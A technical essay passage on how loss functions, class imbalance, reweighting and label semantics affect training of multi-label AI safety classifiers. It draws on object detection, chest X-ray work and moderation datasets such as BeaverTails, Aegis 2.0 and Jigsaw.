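| Text | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, labelled (1, 1, 0) | −0.12 | −0.27 | +0.05 |
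| Chicken question, labelled (0, 0, 0) | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.01 |

Training on the chicken question lowers all three logits, as does training on any all-zero text, because a sigmoid's output is always above zero. The gradient for each logit equals the predicted probability, so it shrinks as the classifier improves. A recipe that already scores 0.001 for violence has almost no further effect on that output, while the chicken question, which scores 0.27, produces a gradient 270 times as large.

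The gradient then passes into the rest of the network. DuoGuard computes each category's output by multiplying the text's vector h (896 numbers) by that category's weights w. The gradient for one category's weights is (p − y) · h, and the gradient for the vector is the sum of (p − y) · w over all twelve categories. For safe text, every y is 0, so every coefficient (p − y) is positive and training moves the vector away from all twelve harm directions at once. DuoGuard has no output for "safe", so there is no safe direction for training to move the vector towards.

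### The same text in a softmax with a "safe" class

A softmax classifier's gradient for each logit is also p − y, but the probabilities and the labels each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero. Suppose the chicken question has the same three harm logits as before and a logit of 0 for a fourth class, "safe".

| Class | Logit | Probability | Label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −4 | 0.013 | 0 | +0.013 |
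| Violence | −1 | 0.264 | 0 | +0.264 |
| Self-harm | −5 | 0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.718 | 1 | −0.282 |

Training on safe text now raises the "safe" logit by as much as it lowers the other three combined. The "safe" output has its own weights, which can encode any evidence that a text is harmless.

Giving safe text a positive "safe" label instead of all zeros doesn't by itself strengthen the training signal. With only two classes, safe and unsafe, the softmax probability of "unsafe" is σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), which is what a single sigmoid would compute from the difference. With several harm categories, softmax and sigmoid training differ because a softmax ties the outputs together. Once the "safe" probability is close to 1, every harm probability must be close to 0, and the corrections nearly stop. With separate sigmoids, a violence output of 0.27 gets the same correction whatever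 the other outputs are.

### Seventeen ones and 9,983 zeros

At the rates Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's production traffic, 10,000 random texts contain 17 hateful ones. The hate label is therefore 1 for 17 texts and 0 for the other 9,983, of which 9,657 are safe and 326 contain other harms. The table shows the summed gradients for the hate logit at three points in training. The last column uses made-up but plausible predictions, averaging 0.4 for hateful texts, 0.001 for safe ones and 0.05 for texts with other harms.

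| Texts | Number | Every p = 0.5 | Every p = 0.0017 | Partly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 17 | −8.5 | −17.0 | −10.2 |
| Safe | 9,657 | +4,828.5 | +16.4 | +9.7 |
| Other harms | 326 | +163.0 | +0.6 | +16.3 |

When every prediction starts at 0.5, the zeros contribute +4,991.5 to the gradient and the ones contribute −8.5. The quickest way to reduce the loss is therefore to lower the hate score for every text, including the hateful ones. An output that learned only how common hate is would settle at a probability of 0.0017, a logit of log(17/9,983) ≈ −6.4. It would classify 99.83% of the texts correctly but would be useless for telling hateful texts from the rest, because it would give every text the same score.

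At that point the gradients from the zeros and the ones balance exactly, however many more zeros there are. The imbalance causes a large early push and a very low starting level, but it doesn't permanently outweigh the hateful texts. The remaining problem is that seventeen examples can't cover many of the ways people express hatred, and changing the loss function doesn't add more examples.

In the last column, the 326 texts with other harms supply 63% of the downward push, although they make up only 3% of the zeros. Most safe texts have become so easy to classify that their gradients nearly vanish.

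At the active-learning sample's proportions, 10,000 texts would include 309 hateful ones, 5,954 safe ones and 3,737 with other harms. A hate output that learned only the base rate would settle at a logit of about −3.4. Texts with other harms would make up about 39% of the zeros for hate, compared with 3% in the previous mixture.

### Telling harm from no harm, and hate from violence

A recipe labelled zero for hate trains the hate output to recognise harmless text. A death threat against a neighbour is also labelled zero for hate, but it differs from a threat against a religious group only in its target, so the output must use the target to classify both correctly. If the training set had only hateful texts and safe ones, the output could treat any threat as hate without increasing the training loss. It would also score well under the 1-vs-benign method, which leaves out texts with other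 harms.

Suppose the hate output learned to separate harmful text from safe text perfectly but couldn't distinguish one harm from another. In the random sample, it would minimize its loss by giving every safe text a score near 0 and every harmful text a score of 17/343, or 0.05. Its total loss on the hate labels would be 68, compared with 125 for an output that always predicts the base rate, so nearly half the loss can be removed without learning anything specific to hate.

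In the active-learning sample, the same knowledge would cut the loss only from 1,379 to 1,092, or 21%. To remove the rest, the output would have to distinguish hate from violence, harassment and sexual content. A classifier therefore learns categories better from a training set with many examples of other harms. Training on mostly safe text rewards the ability to detect harm in general, which all the outputs can share. For a guard model whose main job is to give an overall verdict, that ability may matter most.

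The source of a zero label only roughly indicates how hard the text is to classify. One safe sentence in Markov and colleagues' training data warns that people who threaten to kill all immigrants will go to jail. If the classifier scores that sentence 0.9 for hate, its zero label pushes the hate logit down as strongly as 900 recipes combined that score 0.001 each.

### Background regions in object detection

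Computer vision researchers met this problem years before guard models existed. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) described RetinaNet, a detector that examined about 100,000 candidate boxes per image. Each box had one sigmoid output per kind of object. A box that fitted a car was labelled 1 for "car" and 0 for everything else, and a box of empty road was labelled all zeros. Older two-stage detectors instead classified each box as one kind of object or as background.

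The paper gives 1:1,000 as an example ratio of objects to background. The ratio of hateful texts to other texts in OpenAI's random sample is similar, at about 1:590, but the active-learning sample is much less imbalanced, at 1:31.

RetinaNet's first training run used ordinary cross-entropy, and it quickly diverged, meaning that the loss grew out of control. A change to the starting point solved this. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each logit, and Lin and colleagues set it to

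b = −log((1 − π)/π)

where π is the probability that each output should give at the start. With π = 0.01, the bias is −4.6. Training then worked and reached an average precision (AP) of 30.2 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The exact value of π made little difference.

For a guard model with twelve outputs, the same bias would reduce the starting loss from 8.3 to 0.12 on a safe text, and from 8.3 to 4.7 on a text with one harm. The loss on the harmful text is then about 39 times the loss on the safe one, so harmful texts dominate training from the first step. The network starts out predicting that harm is rare, so it doesn't have to learn this during its first steps.

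A text classifier probably needs a low initial bias less than RetinaNet did. Each safe text has only twelve zeros, while RetinaNet had 100,000 boxes with dozens of outputs each, and a network can learn a low bias by itself. Setting the bias in advance might still help, because the early gradients also reach the pretrained layers, where a strong push in one direction could damage useful features.

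### Weights and the focal loss

Once RetinaNet trained reliably, Lin and colleagues tried multiplying the loss on objects by a weight α and the loss on background by 1 − α. The best value, 0.75, raised AP only from 30.2 to 31.1. A weight of 0.999, roughly what a 1:1,000 ratio of objects to background would suggest, lowered it to 25.1. A fixed weight scales the loss on every zero equally, including the difficult ones that the classifier still needs to learn from.

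The focal loss reduces the loss on an example according to how well the network already handles it. If p_t is the probability given to the correct answer (p for a label of 1, and 1 − p for a label of 0), the loss is

FL = −(1 − p_t)^γ · log p_t

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example whose correct label the network gives a probability of 0.9 has a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, while an example the network gets wrong keeps at least a quarter. Nearly all the loss on background boxes then comes from a small fraction of them.

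| Loss | AP |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the starting bias | 30.2 |
| The same, with α = 0.75 | 31.1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2, α = 0.25 | 34.0 |
| Focal loss, γ = 5, α = 0.25 | 32.2 |

The best focal loss setting gives objects less weight than background, because the positives need no extra weight once the easy zeros contribute little to the loss. Online hard example mining, which discards easy examples altogether, did worse. With a larger network, it scored at most 32.8, compared with 36.0 for the focal loss.

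### Chest X-rays with eight zeros

Medical imaging is a closer precedent, because each image, like each text, has a single label vector. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) collected 108,948 chest X-rays and labelled them for eight diseases. An all-zero vector meant "Normal", and 84,312 of the images (77%) had one.

Wang and colleagues attributed the network's difficulty in learning the diseases to the large number of zeros. They multiplied the loss on every 1 by (P + N)/P and the loss on every 0 by (P + N)/N, where P and N are the numbers of ones and zeros in the current batch of images. This gives the ones and the zeros the same total weight. About 4% of the labels in the whole collection are ones, so each 1 counts about 24 times as much as a 0.

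| Disease | Images | AUC, unweighted | AUC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 10,317 | 0.608 | 0.613 |
| Effusion | 6,331 | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| Mass | 6,046 | 0.553 | 0.561 |
| Atelectasis | 5,789 | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| Pneumothorax | 2,793 | 0.767 | 0.789 |
| Nodule | 1,971 | 0.655 | 0.716 |
| Pneumonia | 1,062 | 0.516 | 0.633 |
| Cardiomegaly | 1,010 | 0.726 | 0.814 |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means chance. Weighting raised it by less than 0.01 for each of the four most common diseases and by between 0.02 and 0.12 for the four rarest. Before weighting, the pneumonia output was barely better than chance, so it had learned little beyond the fact that pneumonia is rare. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the images, so a general rise in the scores can't explain the gains, and the weighting must have changed what the network learned.

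The formula uses one weight for all eight diseases. A follow-up, *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks* (2018), computed a separate weight for each disease in each batch of 128 images. Weights computed this way are unreliable for very rare labels. At the rate of hate in OpenAI's sample, 80% of random batches of 128 texts would contain none. A batch with one hateful text would give it a weight of 128, far below the 588 that the full sample would give.

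Later chest X-ray work hasn't always kept the all-zero design. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) uses a dataset whose fourteen labels include "No Finding". A normal scan gets a 1 for that label, much as safe text gets a 1 of its own in GLiGuard and LionGuard 2.

### A different rule for zeros and ones

The focal loss weakens easy ones as well as easy zeros, which is wasteful when ones are scarce. Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, proposed treating them separately. In their best setting, a label of 1 has ordinary cross-entropy. For a label of 0, they first subtract a margin m from the probability, so that p_m = max(p − m, 0), and then use

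L = −(p_m)^γ · log(1 − p_m)

with γ = 4 and m = 0.05. Any zero whose probability is already below 0.05 has no effect on training at all.

The main test used the COCO photographs, which have 80 possible labels and average 2.9 per image. The scores are mean average precision, which averages a measure close to AUPRC over the categories.

| Loss | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 84.0 |
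| Focal loss | 85.1 |
| Focal loss with a fixed weight | 85.3 |
| Asymmetric loss | 86.6 |

On a much larger collection, Open Images, the asymmetric loss improved the average over categories only from 92.0 to 92.8. Ben-Baruch and colleagues also found that, at the end of training on COCO with cross-entropy, the network's average confidence in the correct answer was 0.23 lower for labels of one than for labels of zero, a gap that the asymmetric loss closed.

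These results transfer only partly to guard models. COCO has nearly three labels per photograph, so most of its zeros presumably come from images that contain some other object. Ben-Baruch and colleagues likewise describe their hard negatives as images that contain confusing categories. For a guard model, the equivalent is a zero from a text with a different harm. In ordinary chatbot traffic, however, 97% of the zeros for hate come from texts with no harm in them.

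For a zero label, the three losses give very different gradients depending on the predicted probability. The gradients below follow from the formulas, with γ = 2 and no α for the focal loss.

| Predicted probability, label 0 | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (a recipe) | 0.001 | 0.000000003 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 0.27 (the chicken question) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
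| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.22 |

The asymmetric loss produces almost no gradient for the chicken question, which doesn't matter if the threshold is 0.5 but could if a customer sets it at 0.25. The last row is more worrying because the gradient drops sharply near 1. This is by design, since a prediction of 0.99 for a zero may mean that the annotator missed the object. In safety data it may equally mean that the classifier has a strong bias, as OpenAI's early classifier had against the phrase "black women." The formula weakens the correction for missed harms and confident false alarms alike. For text whose labels people have checked carefully, cross-entropy or the focal loss seems better.

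### What 0.5 means after reweighting

Changing the balance of zeros and ones also changes what the scores mean. A common weight for the ones in each category, used in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), is the number of zeros divided by the number of ones. For hate in the random sample, this weight is 9,983/17, or about 587.

Consider a group of similar texts, of which a share q is really hateful. If the ones have weight w, the average gradient is (1 − q) · p − w · q · (1 − p). It reaches zero when

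p/(1 − p) = w · q/(1 − q)

A weight of w multiplies the predicted odds by w, which adds log w to the logit. With a weight of 587, the logit rises by 6.4, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.17%. A developer who left the threshold at 0.5 would flag every text that was more likely than average to be hateful. Subtracting 6.4 from the logit would make the score match the real probability again.

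Multiplying a category's whole loss by a constant greater than 1, for zeros and ones alike, does not change the score that minimizes that loss. It only gives the category more influence on the shared layers.

Resampling shifts the scores in the same way. Keeping every hateful text and one in ten of the others has the same effect as giving hateful texts a weight of 10, and Lin and colleagues note that a fixed ratio of objects to background in each batch works as an implicit weight. OpenAI's active learning raised the odds of hate in the sample by a factor of about 19. If it had sampled at random within the hateful texts and within the rest, a score of 0.5 from a model trained on that sample would mean about a 5% probability of hate in ordinary traffic. Active learning doesn't sample at random, so no single correction is exact, and a developer has to calibrate the scores on real traffic.

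Separate weights for each category also distort the overall verdict. Suppose a text has a 1% chance of being hateful and a 1% chance of being sexual. The zeros-to-ones weight is 587 for hate but only 66 for sexual content, which is far more common, so the scores are 0.86 and 0.40. DuoGuard's maximum rule would call the text unsafe because of hate, even though both harms are equally unlikely. Any guard model that takes the maximum of weighted outputs will be biased towards its rarest categories unless someone corrects the scores first.

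The focal and asymmetric losses change the scores too, even without weights. These figures assume a network that minimises its loss exactly.

| Loss | Score for a real probability of 5% | Real probability at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.05 | 50% |
| The same, with ones weighted by 587 | 0.97 | 0.17% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Asymmetric loss, γ = 4, m = 0.05 | 0.42 | 13% |

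The focal loss leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged but pulls all other scores towards it, so 0.5 is the only threshold that keeps its usual meaning. Only unweighted cross-entropy gives scores that a developer can read as probabilities, and only if the training data have the same mix of text as the traffic.

In principle, weighting a category in the loss changes all its scores without changing their order, so AUPRC would stay the same and a new threshold would undo the effect. In practice, this doesn't hold exactly because networks don't fit the probabilities perfectly, as the gains on rare chest diseases show. Any comparison of losses should choose a new threshold for each model, because otherwise it mostly measures how far each loss has moved the scores.

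### Tests on safety classifiers

The gradients and score shifts follow from the loss functions and apply to any guard model that uses those losses. Experiments are needed to show whether a different loss makes a guard model more accurate. Few exist, and none seems to isolate the effect of all-zero labels.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared six methods for handling imbalance, but with one safe-or-unsafe label per text. They gave about 6,000 prompts to each of seven open models, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. About 3.66% of the pairs are harmful, close to the share in OpenAI's traffic. They fine-tuned five classifiers and used a validation set to choose the best method for each.

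| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | ordinary cross-entropy | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling harmful pairs | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | weighted loss | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | oversampling harmful pairs | 0.685 |
| LAYA | focal loss | 0.706 |

No strategy was best for every classifier. Mishra and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning works poorly with so few harmful examples, yet it was the best choice for one of the five classifiers. The table lists only the best strategy for each classifier, so it's unclear how much the weighted loss helped Llama Guard. They also chose mainly by recall, which favours any strategy that raises the scores unless the threshold is raised too. They did refit the thresholds for the final results, which was necessary because oversampling until 20% of the examples are harmful turns a real probability of 13% into a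 score of 0.5.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a multi-label Polish classifier with five sigmoid outputs, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They used a focal loss and R-Drop, which runs each text through the network twice with different random parts switched off and penalises differences between the two predictions. Using binary cross-entropy instead lowered the average F1 over the five categories from 0.633 to 0.505 on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial prompts. Removing R-Drop alone lowered it by only 0.02.

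Górski and colleagues conclude that the focal loss and R-Drop are essential for data like theirs, but their test set is too unbalanced to support that. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, and F1 for that category dropped from 0.400 to zero, which accounts for 0.08 of the 0.128 lost. The set also contains no safe text, so the comparison can't show how either loss affects false alarms on text labelled all zeros.

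The same team tested separate weights for each category, which raised average F1 on text similar to the training data but lowered it on Gadzi Język and made the scores less well calibrated. On four public Polish test sets that do include negatives, the original model, the weighted one and a third variant differed by 0.4 to 5.1 F1 points, which the team regards as noise. This comparison is the closest to a fair test of class weights on a multi-label safety classifier, and it showed no reliable benefit.

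An earlier version of Baszta gave crime prompts an average crime score of 0.83 on familiar data but only 0.19 on Gadzi Język. Górski and colleagues attribute the drop to a focal loss with a high γ. That is doubtful, because the arithmetic above shows that the focal loss pulls low scores up. The style of the prompts is a more likely cause. Gadzi Język consists of commands such as "Devise a strategy", whereas most of the training text consists of statements. Adding 340 synthetic crime commands raised the average towards 0.55.

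All-zero text proved essential for setting the thresholds. The team first fitted them on part of Gadzi Język, where 97% of the prompts are about crime. With so few negative examples, the best threshold for crime was 0.025, and the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. The team then refitted the thresholds, with the network's weights unchanged, on 2,297 texts from a collection in which 38% were safe. The share of safe texts with at least one flag fell to 5.5%, but the average F1 on the full set of adversarial prompts fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

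## BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and Jigsaw, and what a zero means

The gradient p − y is computed as if every label were correct. Training on a zero for hate lowers the hate score whether the annotator checked the text and found no hate, missed hate that was there, or never had the chance to report it. Three public datasets show how human judgments become ones and zeros, and how much the meaning of a zero can vary.

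*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of questions and answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dataset from NVIDIA, usually written Aegis 2.0. Google's Jigsaw unit released the oldest of the three datasets, a collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, for a 2018 competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

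| | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 333,963 judgments of 99,734 question-answer pairs | 34,248 prompts and prompt-response pairs | 223,549 comments |
| Harm categories | 14 | 12 core, 9 finer, and "Other" | 6 |
| Annotators per text | 3.3 on average | about 3 | several, with a majority vote |
| No harm | 44.6% | 35%, or 48% with doubtful cases | about 90% |
| Several harms | some, no share given | some, no share given | at least 40% or so of harmful comments |
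| Agreement | 81.7% on safe or unsafe | about 74% | no figure given |

### Fourteen questions about each answer

Ji and colleagues had an early open model, Alpaca-7B, answer provocative questions that people had written to test chatbots, several times each. More than 70 crowdworkers then checked the question-answer pairs against the 14 categories, which range from hate speech to animal abuse. They could call a pair safe only after confirming that it was "risk-neutral" in all 14.

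The label describes the question and answer together. If someone asks how to steal from a grocery store and the answer is that stealing is illegal, the pair gets fourteen zeros. A developer who trained a prompt guard on the question alone, using the pair's label, would teach it that the question is harmless.

Crowdworkers agreed on safe or unsafe 81.68% of the time. Two people labelling at random in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.63 if the 81.68% measures agreement between pairs of annotators.

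Agreement was much lower at the start. For the first two weeks, annotators judged the safety of each pair in a single step, and the research team rejected every batch. Ji and colleagues then split the judgment into 14 yes-or-no questions, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. Practice and training must account for part of that increase, but it is better evidence than Markov and colleagues had that categories help people agree on a verdict.

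The categories overlap a good deal. Hate speech and discrimination have a correlation of 0.41. Violence also correlates with "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior". Both can apply to the same text because the violence category includes helping with crimes that need no physical force.

The number of ones also doesn't measure how bad a text is. Ji and colleagues trained a chatbot with a penalty based on 14 binary classifiers, one per category. When they used the highest of the 14 probabilities as the penalty, GPT-4 judged the chatbot more harmless than the original Alpaca-7B in 64.5% of comparisons. When they used the average instead, the figure was 59.1%. They suggest that a text flagged in several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than a text flagged in one.

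### Aegis 2.0 and the doubtful cases

Twelve annotators labelled 29,048 of the samples in Aegis 2.0. The other 5,200 are refusals that a language model wrote on request. Unlike the crowdworkers for BeaverTails, the annotators had an explicit "Safe" label, and a third option called "Needs Caution" for texts they couldn't judge from the context.

By majority vote, 10,196 of the samples were safe, 15,012 were unsafe and 3,840 needed caution. For their own models, Ghosh and colleagues counted the samples that needed caution as safe, which gave 14,036 safe examples. More than a quarter of these "safe" examples are therefore ones that most annotators did not label safe. A developer who wants a stricter guard can count the samples that needed caution as unsafe instead, but storing them as rows of zeros removes that option because they then have the same labels as harmless text such as recipes.

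Annotators were also told to choose the smallest set of categories that fits. In one published example, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught. The labels are illegal weapons and criminal planning, and violence gets a zero, although many readers would have ticked it.

If no category fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues sorted these descriptions into the nine finer categories, such as malware, fraud and manipulation. A harmful text outside the core list therefore still has a label that marks it as harmful, which DuoGuard's twelve outputs can't provide. As published on Hugging Face, *Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0* keeps the safe-or-unsafe labels in separate fields from the list of violated categories, which can be empty.

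People labelled whole conversations, which left open whether the response in an unsafe conversation was itself unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues used three language models to label those responses. They took the majority vote on safe or unsafe, but kept every category that any model named. If each model wrongly adds a given category to 5% of responses, independently of the others, the combined labels wrongly include that category for about 14% of responses. The model labels in Aegis 2.0 may therefore have too many ones, whereas the human labels tend to have too few.

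### Six labels and a majority vote

Jigsaw has six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. According to the TensorFlow Datasets catalogue, a label is 1 if most annotators thought it applied and 0 otherwise. The catalogue lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments.

*Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of the comments children see on YouTube, used Jigsaw's training set and gives its label counts. About 143,000 comments have no harm label. Among the rest, 15,294 are toxic, 8,449 obscene, 7,877 insulting, 1,405 hateful towards an identity and 478 threatening.

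These figures give a lower limit on the overlap. Roughly 16,600 comments have at least one label, and all but about 1,300 of those have the toxic label. At most about 1,300 of the 8,449 obscene comments lack the toxic label, so at least about 7,000 comments have both. That is over 40% of the harmful comments, before counting any other combination. The overlap is partly by design, because *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) describes obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate as sub-labels of the two toxic ones.

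Hugging Face's card for the dataset leaves the annotation process section blank and gives no agreement rate. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), people relabelled small samples of three toxic-text datasets. Their labels matched the originals much more often for Jigsaw's data than for the other two, but a stricter way of combining the new labels produced far more disagreement in all three.

A majority vote also discards information. If four annotators out of ten see a threat, the stored label is 0, the same as if nobody had. Jigsaw's later collection, Civil Comments, instead stores each label as the fraction of raters who thought it applied, and *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) reports that 0.5 or more counts as toxic for evaluation. Binary cross-entropy works with fractional labels, so a developer can train on them directly.

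### Checked, unasked and missed

A zero for a category can record three different events:

- **An annotator checked for the harm and didn't find it.** The fourteen zeros of a safe pair in BeaverTails are of this kind, at least when the crowdworker was careful.
- **Nobody asked.** Jigsaw's annotators had no self-harm label to apply. The same problem can affect part of a dataset: *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that annotators recorded which identities a comment mentions for only 450,000 of its 1.8 million comments. For the other 1.35 million, a zero under "female" would be an invention.
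- **The harm was there, but the label doesn't show it.** An annotator may have overlooked it, the majority may have outvoted the person who noticed, or the instructions may have discouraged a second category.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), three groups of raters scored 25,500 comments for toxicity on a scale from −2 to 1, where 0 means "unsure" and 1 means "not toxic". Someone who loaded those scores as ordinary labels would mark the harmless comments as harmful and the doubtful ones as safe.

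### How merging creates a false "safe"

No single dataset covers every harm, so developers combine several. Suppose they train a classifier with outputs for hate, violence and self-harm on Jigsaw's comments and on posts that people have labelled as suicidal or not.

One of the Jigsaw comments is a calm message in which the writer says goodbye and describes a plan to die that night. It isn't rude, obscene or threatening to anybody else, so a careful annotator gives it none of the six labels, and users of the dataset treat it as "non-toxic". That judgment is correct, but the developer makes an error by converting "non-toxic" into a row of zeros for the new list of harm categories.

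| Label vector for the message | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Jigsaw's annotators established | 0 | 0 | not asked |
| What the merged training set contains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What it should contain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training on the merged row lowers the self-harm score for a suicidal message. Such messages are probably rare on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but self-harm examples are scarce in other datasets too. The original Llama Guard trained on about 67 self-harm prompts, so a few dozen suicidal messages wrongly labelled zero would matter. Each one also does more damage than a correct zero, because a classifier that has begun to recognise self-harm gives these messages high scores, and the gradient for a zero equals the score.

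Merging can also produce incorrect labels of 1. The BeaverTails guidelines count strong subjective opinions on politics as unsafe, a rule that most other taxonomies lack. A developer who maps that category onto "hate" because nothing else is close will teach the classifier that a one-sided answer about a president is hate speech.

Ji and colleagues' test of OpenAI's 2023 moderation service shows how large the mismatches can be. They ran it on four models' answers to 140 harmful prompts. For terrorism, privacy violations, and drugs and weapons, it flagged none of the answers from Alpaca 7B and 13B, although human annotators, GPT-4 and Ji and colleagues' own classifier had unanimously flagged at least half of them. OpenAI's list had no category for these harms, so the zeros were correct under its policy, but the same zeros would be false in a dataset built on the BeaverTails taxonomy.

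### What missed labels do to the scores

Suppose annotators miss a fraction m of the truly hateful texts, at random, and give them a zero for hate. Consider a group of similar texts that are all certainly hateful. A share 1 − m of them have the label 1 and the rest have 0, so the average loss for the group is

−(1 − m) · log p − m · log(1 − p)

The average gradient for the logit is p − (1 − m), which is zero when p = 1 − m. The best-fitting probability for text that is certainly hateful is therefore 1 − m instead of 1. More generally, a text with a true probability q of being hateful gets a score of (1 − m) · q.

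| Share of hate missed (m) | Score for certain hate | Real probability at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | no text scores this high |

Once m exceeds 0.5, a classifier that fits its training data perfectly scores even the most blatant hate below 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 it never flags hate. The false zeros from merging have the same effect. If 200 suicidal messages from one source are labelled 1 and 300 similar ones from another are labelled 0, then m is 0.6 and the classifier learns to score such messages at 0.4.

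A developer who knows m can correct for it by dividing the scores by 1 − m, or by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5 · (1 − m). An audit that includes texts the model scores highly, as OpenAI's did, gives a rough estimate of m. Random misses don't change the order of the scores, so in principle AUPRC on correctly labelled text stays the same.

But annotators don't miss hateful texts at random. They may overlook 10% of those that contain a slur and 70% of those that rely on a hint or a code word. A text that is certainly hateful then scores 0.9 if it contains a slur and 0.3 if it is veiled. A text with a slur and a 40% chance of being hateful, perhaps a quotation, scores 0.36 and ranks above the veiled attack. Neither changing the threshold nor dividing all scores by a single value of 1 − m corrects that ranking.

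Majority votes make this pattern worse. If each of three annotators independently notices a harm 90% of the time, the majority misses only 3% of cases. If each notices it 40% of the time, the majority misses 65%, more than the 60% a single annotator would miss. Voting corrects occasional slips on obvious harms, but when most annotators overlook a harm, it discards the labels of those who noticed it.

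Missed labels distort the test results too. If a test set contains 100 hateful texts and annotators missed 20 of them, a perfect classifier flags all 100 and gets a precision of 0.80. A worse classifier that missed the same 20 texts would get 1.00.

### Leaving unknown labels out

If nobody checked a category, the most direct remedy is to remove its term from the loss:

L = Σ_c k_c · ℓ(y_c, p_c)

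Here k_c is 1 if an annotator checked the text for category c and 0 if not. For the goodbye message from Jigsaw, the hate and violence terms stay and the self-harm term disappears, so training on the message no longer lowers its self-harm score. This technique, called masking, needs only a record of what each source's annotators were asked.

A text's overall label should be "unsafe" if any category is labelled 1, whatever the unknown labels would have been. It should be "safe" only if every category was checked and labelled 0. If the checked categories are all 0 but others are unknown, the overall label is unknown too. Jigsaw's data has no self-harm label, so with a taxonomy that includes self-harm, this rule excludes all 143,000 of its harmless-looking comments from the safe examples, although most of them surely are safe. A developer may reasonably prefer to have a model screen them for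 the unchecked categories.

Masking doesn't help when an annotator was asked about a category and missed the harm. It also fails if a category's only known labels are ones. Suppose each unsafe text has a single recorded category and the developer masks all the others. The classifier can then bring the loss to zero by predicting every category for every text. Training therefore needs some zeros, either from text that people have checked or from assumptions.

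### Relabelling and single positive labels

A model can supply the missing labels instead. Ghosh and colleagues used a jury of three models to label responses. When they trained on the conversation's label for both the prompt and the response, a polite refusal of an unsafe request counted as unsafe, and F1 for judging responses was only 0.51 on WildGuardTest and 0.52 on XSTest. Every version trained on the jury's labels scored at least 0.74 on WildGuardTest and 0.78 on XSTest. The jury was mostly correcting safe responses labelled unsafe, not wrong zeros, but the size of the gain shows how much bad labels can lower a classifier's score.

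The new labels may miss the same harms that the labelling model misses. If a developer had used OpenAI's 2023 service to fill in labels for terrorism, the result would again have been false zeros, but they would have looked as if they had been checked. A relabelling model needs the target taxonomy's definitions, and people should check a sample of its zeros as well as its ones.

Cole and colleagues (2021) studied an extreme version of this problem in computer vision. In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, they trained image classifiers on pictures that each had one confirmed category, with every other label unknown. The simple approach counts the unknowns as zeros. They also tried losses that constrain the expected number of categories per image, which stops the classifier from predicting every category or none. Their results were competitive with full labelling, with an order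 of magnitude fewer labels.

Later work estimates the missing labels explicitly. In *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Arroyo (2023) trained a "teacher" network on the single labels, then trained a "student" network on the teacher's predictions as if they were a complete set of labels. The student performed almost as well as a network trained on the real full set. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an estimate of the full-label loss that is correct on average even though only one label per example is known. The method assigns each missing label a value between 0 and 1, and the paper tests it on twelve multi-label datasets with most of their labels removed.

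The unsafe half of Llama Guard's original training data is much the same, with one recorded category per text and no reliable labels for the others. The vision methods assume that every example has at least one category, which is true of nearly all photographs but not of safe text such as a recipe. Texts in OpenAI's traffic had about 0.03 harms each on average. A developer could apply the methods only to the unsafe texts and keep checked zeros for the safe ones, but the published results are for images and other standard multi-label data, so the benefit for a guard model is unproven.

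### How many categories to use

A longer taxonomy leaves fewer harms that annotators are never asked about, but it also gives them more chances to miss something and gives the classifier fewer examples of each harm to learn from. Some recent benchmarks have adopted longer taxonomies, and others have adopted shorter ones.

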